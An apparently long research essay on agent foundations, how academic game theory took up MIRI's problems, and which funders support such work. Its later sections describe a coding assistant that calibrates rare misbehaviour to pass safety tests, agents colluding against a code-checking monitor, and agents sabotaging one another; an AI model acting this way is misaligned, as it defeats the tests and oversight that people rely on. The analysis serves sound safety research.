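Program equilibrium fits the third area fairly well. An applicant could argue that tiling does too, because an agent that approves a successor and an agent that trusts a stranger's program both have to reason about behaviour they can't fully predict. But the fund is for large groups of agents with different owners, and research in this area is meant to stress-test protocols. Logical counterfactuals are further from all four areas. Applications closed on 9 August, and CAIF expected to announce the awards in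 the autumn.

Schmidt Sciences is more likely to fund work on tiling. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) welcomes proposals that don't match its listed questions exactly, provided they serve the same scientific aims. Its exclusions include policy, product engineering and projects solely about interpretability, but not mathematical theory. It also calls for research on which properties of a stronger model a weaker overseer can reliably verify, and on oversight that keeps working as the gap in ability grows. This is close to Vingean reflection with a person as the weaker party, and Demski gives trust between people and AI as one of his main reasons for studying tiling.

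Schmidt Sciences observes that most work on overseeing superhuman systems has been theoretical, and it wants to encourage experiments. A proposal that offered only theorems about idealized agents would therefore be at a disadvantage. Its closest question to logical counterfactuals is when a model's internal representations support counterfactual planning. This concerns what trained networks do, whereas MIRI wanted to know what an ideal agent should conclude.

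ARIA's nearly £50 million programme, *Scaling Trust*, is meant to let AI agents securely coordinate, negotiate and verify one another's behaviour on people's behalf. "Trust" here mostly means security between parties who might cheat. Before the main programme, ARIA funded 14 short projects on subjects such as supply-chain data, digital identity and robots. One was about formally verified coordination between agents, so a researcher with Kumar's skills might get funding for work on checking another agent's code, but it would be much harder to get funding for work on an agent's trust in its own smarter successor.

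None of these funders has ruled out the neglected problems, but an applicant would have to connect those problems to experiments, current models or groups of agents. A researcher who wanted to work on logical counterfactuals exactly as MIRI posed them would have little reason to apply.

### Did funding create the research?

Funding from safety donors cannot have been the original cause of academic interest in program equilibrium and imperfect recall, because both had an academic literature well before CAIF began in 2021.

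Academic standing also affects funding, because donors prefer researchers who already have a record. Conitzer was a full professor at Duke before FOCAL began, and had been the youngest there when he was promoted, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*. A donor interested in tiling had no equally prominent professor to support. The funding explanation is therefore not fully independent of the foothold explanation, since a problem with an academic literature also has established academics who can ask for money.

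A donor could fairly test this explanation by funding university work on one of the neglected problems. The nearest case is Kumar's 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute for work on reflective reasoning at Cambridge, which supported a research project but did not create a field. This shows that a university grant isn't sufficient. It is weaker evidence of what a larger sum could have done, because one researcher's grant isn't comparable to $3.5 million for a lab. Nobody appears to have offered a university that much to work on tiling.

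Funding affected who could make a career of this research. On its *Announcements* page, CAIF invited applications for a postdoctoral post at FOCAL and encouraged students who wanted to join the lab to apply for doctorates at Carnegie Mellon. Its grant to FOCAL also supported workshops, online seminars and visitors. CAIF helped pay for a postdoctoral researcher in a new group at Oxford, and later offered fellowships to current and future doctoral students, with a deadline in November 2025.

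Funded positions for students may matter more than the sums suggest. A doctoral student has several years to learn from a supervisor how to judge which problems to pursue, a skill Soares found very hard to pass on, and can later take that skill to another university. MIRI ran workshops and summer programmes, but it spent most of its 2017 grant on its own staff. In 2025, Demski ran a project on tiling with four mentees through AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme. The project lasted about three and a half months, and participants were expected to work ten hours a week. Demski wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* that nobody was paying him for it.

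Donors may also have affected which examples researchers use. CAIF wants results that help make AI systems more cooperative, not just results that matter in the researcher's own field. A game theorist can partly meet this condition by illustrating a theorem with AI agents instead of drivers or poker players, without changing the proof. But Conitzer had already used a driving assistant to illustrate imperfect recall in 2019, so donors more likely encouraged the interest in AI examples than created it.

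Carnegie Mellon hosted five-day conferences on agent foundations in March 2025 and March 2026, each planned for about 35 people. The proposed topics for 2025 included neglected problems such as reflective stability, logical counterfactuals and updateless decision theory. Attendance was free, but the organizers couldn't pay for travel or accommodation. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU!* listed broader subjects for 2026, including decision theory, causality, logical induction and bounded optimality.

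These meetings introduced people at the university that houses FOCAL to MIRI's problems. But Iliad, which also runs the conferences where Demski presented his papers on trust, chose the 2026 participants itself. A week of talks also does not create doctoral places or commit a department to the subject.

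## Whether academic reframing weakened the safety motivation

When academics take up a problem, they usually describe it in terms their colleagues recognize. A safety researcher may then worry about dilution, meaning that the published version keeps the mathematics but loses the reason for studying it. One can check a paper for this by asking three questions:

- Does the paper name the risk that made the problem important?
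- Does its model keep the assumption that connects the problem to safety? For the off switch, this is the assumption that designers may have given the agent the wrong goal.
- Has anyone used the result for safety, by designing, checking or criticizing a safety measure and not just by proving another theorem?

The table applies these tests to six prominent papers, one or two for each of the four problems that universities have worked on most. The papers are not a random sample.

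| Paper | Names the risk? | Keeps the assumption? | Used for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conitzer and Oesterheld, on cooperative AI | Yes: interacting AI systems could cause disasters | Yes: agents can read each other's code | No known use |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, on the off switch | Yes: a robot could disable its off switch | Partly: the human can err, but the robot's beliefs are right | Only in further theory |
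| Carey and Everitt, on human control | Yes: a system could manipulate people or ignore a request to stop | Mostly: the agent can create subagents | No known use |
| *Imperfect-Recall Games* | In passing | Yes: the agent can't recall how it acted in a test | The model of forgetting, yes; the complexity theorems, no |
| Tewolde and colleagues, on algorithms and benchmarks | Yes: an agent could behave well only in tests | Yes: the agent can't tell tests from real use | No known use |
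| Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, on bounded rationality | No | Partly: the agent has limited computing power but no beliefs about its future reasoning | No known use |

Five of the six papers name a risk, and none drops the key assumption completely. They do worst on the third test, but most of MIRI's own theorems would fail it too.

### Signs of dilution

The work on imperfect recall best supports the claim that academic reframing diluted the safety motivation. *Imperfect-Recall Games* motivates its subject with poker, privacy, teams, distributed agents and copies of a single agent. AI testing gets two sentences as an example of the last of these, and the complexity theorems do not depend on it.

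Tewolde and colleagues spend a full paragraph on testing, but their main finding is that regret matching beats the usual optimization methods. They rely on an earlier theorem that finding the best plan for a forgetful agent is equivalent to maximizing a polynomial over a set of probabilities. An engineer with such a polynomial could therefore use their algorithms without thinking about AI.

Academics have also simplified the agents. The robot in the off-switch game can't build a successor, and the players in games of imperfect recall can't rewrite themselves. MIRI's researchers considered these abilities central to the danger.

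But MIRI also left safety out of some of its papers. Soares recalled that the HOL paper "strips out the AI motivation entirely". Other safety researchers have done something similar on purpose. Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for academics. In a later forum post, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that much of this audience wouldn't have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, so they revisited many of the same research areas in the post, this time in terms of existential risk.

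MIRI was more willing to change its introductions than its problems. Soares defended the unusual set-up of the paper on delayed answers, arguing that most of the usual simplifications would break its link to the problem MIRI wanted to solve.

### What Conitzer and his funders say they want

Conitzer has explained his aims to safety audiences several times. He writes in the Future of Life Institute's *Vincent Conitzer* that AI systems will increasingly deal with each other directly, with little or no chance for people to step in. If each system stubbornly pursues its own objective, all parties may end up far worse off than if they had cooperated. He thinks designers can avoid some of these outcomes because AI agents don't have to resemble people.

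In December 2023 he presented Conitzer and Oesterheld's programme in a talk for FAR.AI, a safety research organization. One of his examples was a biology book that two sellers on Amazon priced by algorithm. One algorithm set its price slightly below the competitor's, and the other at about 1.27 times the competitor's. Each round of updates raised both prices by roughly a quarter, and the price reached $24 million before anyone intervened. That did little harm, but he worried about similar interactions in electricity grids and warfare.

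Conitzer told this audience that "aligning individual AI systems is not enough". He showed a game between two AI agents whose objectives were very close to what people wanted but differed slightly from each other. Some outcomes were good for everyone, yet the only equilibrium was as bad as possible. He called his field's remedy, cooperation through readable source code, "very theoretical and probably very brittle".

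Such statements are weak evidence, because researchers have a reason to tell a safety audience that their work concerns safety. The selection criteria of Conitzer's funder are better evidence, since an applicant who ignores them can lose a grant. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) asks for work that will matter for the most advanced systems, including future ones, and lists theory with very restrictive assumptions among the work less likely to qualify. It also favours research with a clear path to very large-scale benefits, such as ways to avoid the most severe conflicts involving AI.

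The same guidelines generally exclude work on aligning one AI agent with one person, which rules out the off-switch game and most of MIRI's original list. CAIF therefore encourages researchers to keep a safety motivation, but to apply it to different problems.

### Forgetful agents and AI testing

The best case against dilution comes from research on testing AI systems that may behave strategically. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses imperfect recall to examine *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. All five authors, including Conitzer, work at universities.

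They don't assume that the system has desires or understanding, only that it acts as if it reasoned strategically. Evolution can produce such behaviour without any reasoning. In one experiment, researchers evolving digital organisms wanted to avoid fast replicators, so they checked replication rates in test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast everywhere else.

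Kovařík and colleagues' main example is a coding assistant. A company tests it 1,000 times, deploys it only if it never writes insecure code in the tests, and then uses it 10,000 times. Before the tests, the company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it prefers to write insecure code once deployed.

If a misaligned assistant misbehaved on a fixed 1 per cent of tasks, its probability of passing all 1,000 tests would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The company could then be almost certain that an assistant that passed was safe. But a strategic assistant that recognized the tests would behave in all of them and misbehave in all 10,000 real uses, so passing would be no evidence of safety.

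An assistant that can't tell tests from real use is in the absent-minded driver's position, and has to misbehave with the same probability *p* on every task. If it gains 1 from each insecure program after deployment and nothing otherwise, its expected gain is:

10,000 × *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

This is highest at *p* = 1/1001. The assistant then has a 37 per cent chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it writes about 10 insecure programs afterwards. Passing only lowers the probability that it is misaligned from 50 to 27 per cent. The main benefit of the tests is that the assistant misbehaves about 10 times after deployment instead of 10,000. With 10,000 tests, it would still pass 37 per cent of the time, but it would write only about one insecure program afterwards.

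This benefit can disappear if real tasks contain clues that never occur in tests. Suppose one real task in a hundred contains such a clue. The assistant does best by misbehaving on every task with a clue and on no others. It passes any number of tests and then writes about 100 insecure programs. Adding tests doesn't help, so the company should remove the clues instead.

If tests, rather than real tasks, often contain clues, a task without a clue is probably real, and the assistant may misbehave on it. Running more tests can then help, because a test that happens to contain no clue can catch the assistant.

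Kovařík and colleagues warn against applying these numbers to real systems. For example, an assistant might find ways to cause harm that the company can't recognize, and it would then have no reason to comply fully even in tests. They propose using the models to find hidden assumptions in a safety case, and haven't tested them on an actual product.

The application is still an advance on MIRI's agenda. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein doubted that good behaviour in trials would show that a system was safe, but they had no method for calculating how much a given trial would reveal. Game theorists supplied one by working on a problem that wasn't on MIRI's list.

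Economists have methods for deciding what players should learn and when, but existing versions assume perfect recall. Kovařík and colleagues also want theorists to extend these methods to forgetful players, because evaluators could use them to design better tests. They suggest choosing an AI system's preferences or decision theory to make it easier to evaluate, which would give the field's older questions a practical purpose.

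### Cooperation against people

A paper on cooperation could pass all three tests for dilution and still describe something dangerous, because AI systems may cooperate with each other at people's expense. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prisoners cooperate by keeping silent, and the prosecutor loses. Suppose one AI system writes code and a second checks it for sabotage, and both do better by their own goals if the second stays silent. A FairBot-style proof could support that bargain as well as any other. The payoffs cover only the two players, so the theorem leaves out the effect on people who rely on the check.

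Critch, who proved the bounded version of the FairBot result, raised this concern in a ranking of research areas. In 2020, Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten areas by how much new contributions would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He called the scores entirely subjective. These are six of them, out of 10:

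| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by interacting, a low score because he expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. He thought the most useful projects taught separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since this could prevent destructive conflicts. But he warned that even this work could help machines collude and exclude people, who might gradually lose influence and eventually be replaced.

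Critch ranked agent foundations seventh for helpfulness and first for educational value. He argued that small errors in the basic theory matter because society will depend on huge numbers of AI decisions. To be 55 per cent sure that a million operations are all safe, one must be about 99.99994 per cent sure of each. He thought work aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful, but that general insights into agency could also be misused.

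Most of the recent agent foundations work that Critch listed as good came from MIRI, Conitzer's group (then at Duke), and Joseph Halpern's group at Cornell. He evidently didn't see the academic work as a diluted version of MIRI's.

Paul Christiano disputed the ranking in his replies to Critch. He argued that if developers can control what their systems try to do, fewer systems will competently do things nobody wants, which reduces the risk directly. Systems that each represent one person's interests could then deal with one another through markets and democracies. Critch answered that he expects the largest share of catastrophes to come from problems other than individual systems having the wrong objective. Someone who agrees with Christiano has less reason to welcome academics' move from single agents to groups.

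Cooperative AI researchers now treat collusion as a danger in its own right. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, lists it as one of three main ways groups of AI agents can fail, along with conflict and miscoordination. The foundation also held a seminar in April 2026 on auditing AI systems for collusion.

In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, groups of AI agents took part in cyberattacks, sometimes by coordinating in ways nobody had authorized. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a comment published by CAIF, Anderson (2026) concludes from these incidents that a group of agents doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members. He cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group can fail to be corrigible even if each agent in it is corrigible. None of the academic versions of corrigibility in the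 off-switch literature covers that case, since they all involve a single agent and its subagents.

Anderson also points to training, since an agent that has learned to work under a coordinating agent may drop its own task too readily when a group assigns it another. But he warns against treating collusion as the only problem. In an experiment by Anthropic, agents with conflicting goals in a shared codebase tried to shut each other down and escalated to sabotage. Making agents less willing to follow a group could therefore reduce collusion but increase conflict.

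Theorems about cooperation are relevant to both dangers, but they don't show which agreements are good for people. This difficulty doesn't arise in Conitzer's examples because everyone, including the systems' owners, loses when cooperation fails. To apply the theory to an AI system that supervises another, researchers would have to add the interests of the people outside the game.

### Wording or choice of problem

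A paper's wording is a poor guide to whether it weakened the problem. The HOL paper left out most of the safety motivation but kept the difficult question of how a program can justify trusting another program that reasons the same way. The off-switch paper is explicitly about controlling AI, but its theorem leaves out the design errors that an off switch is meant to guard against.

A missing motivation is also easier to repair than a missing part of the model. Kovařík and colleagues could apply imperfect recall to AI testing, although the older papers were about drivers and poker, because the model already contained an agent that couldn't tell where it was. If a model has no successors, rewriting the paper's introduction won't produce a theory of trustworthy successors.

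Wording still affects who continues the work. The HOL paper used self-updating programs as its motivation but barely mentioned AI safety, so an expert in theorem provers could build on it without considering the safety problem. But academics' choice of problems weakened the safety motivation more than their wording did, and CAIF's focus on agents with different owners reinforces that choice.

In Kovařík and colleagues' example, a company hopes to use a coding assistant to help train future AI systems, but their model includes only the insecure programs that the assistant itself writes. Even a perfect test of the assistant wouldn't establish that the systems it helps to train will be safe.
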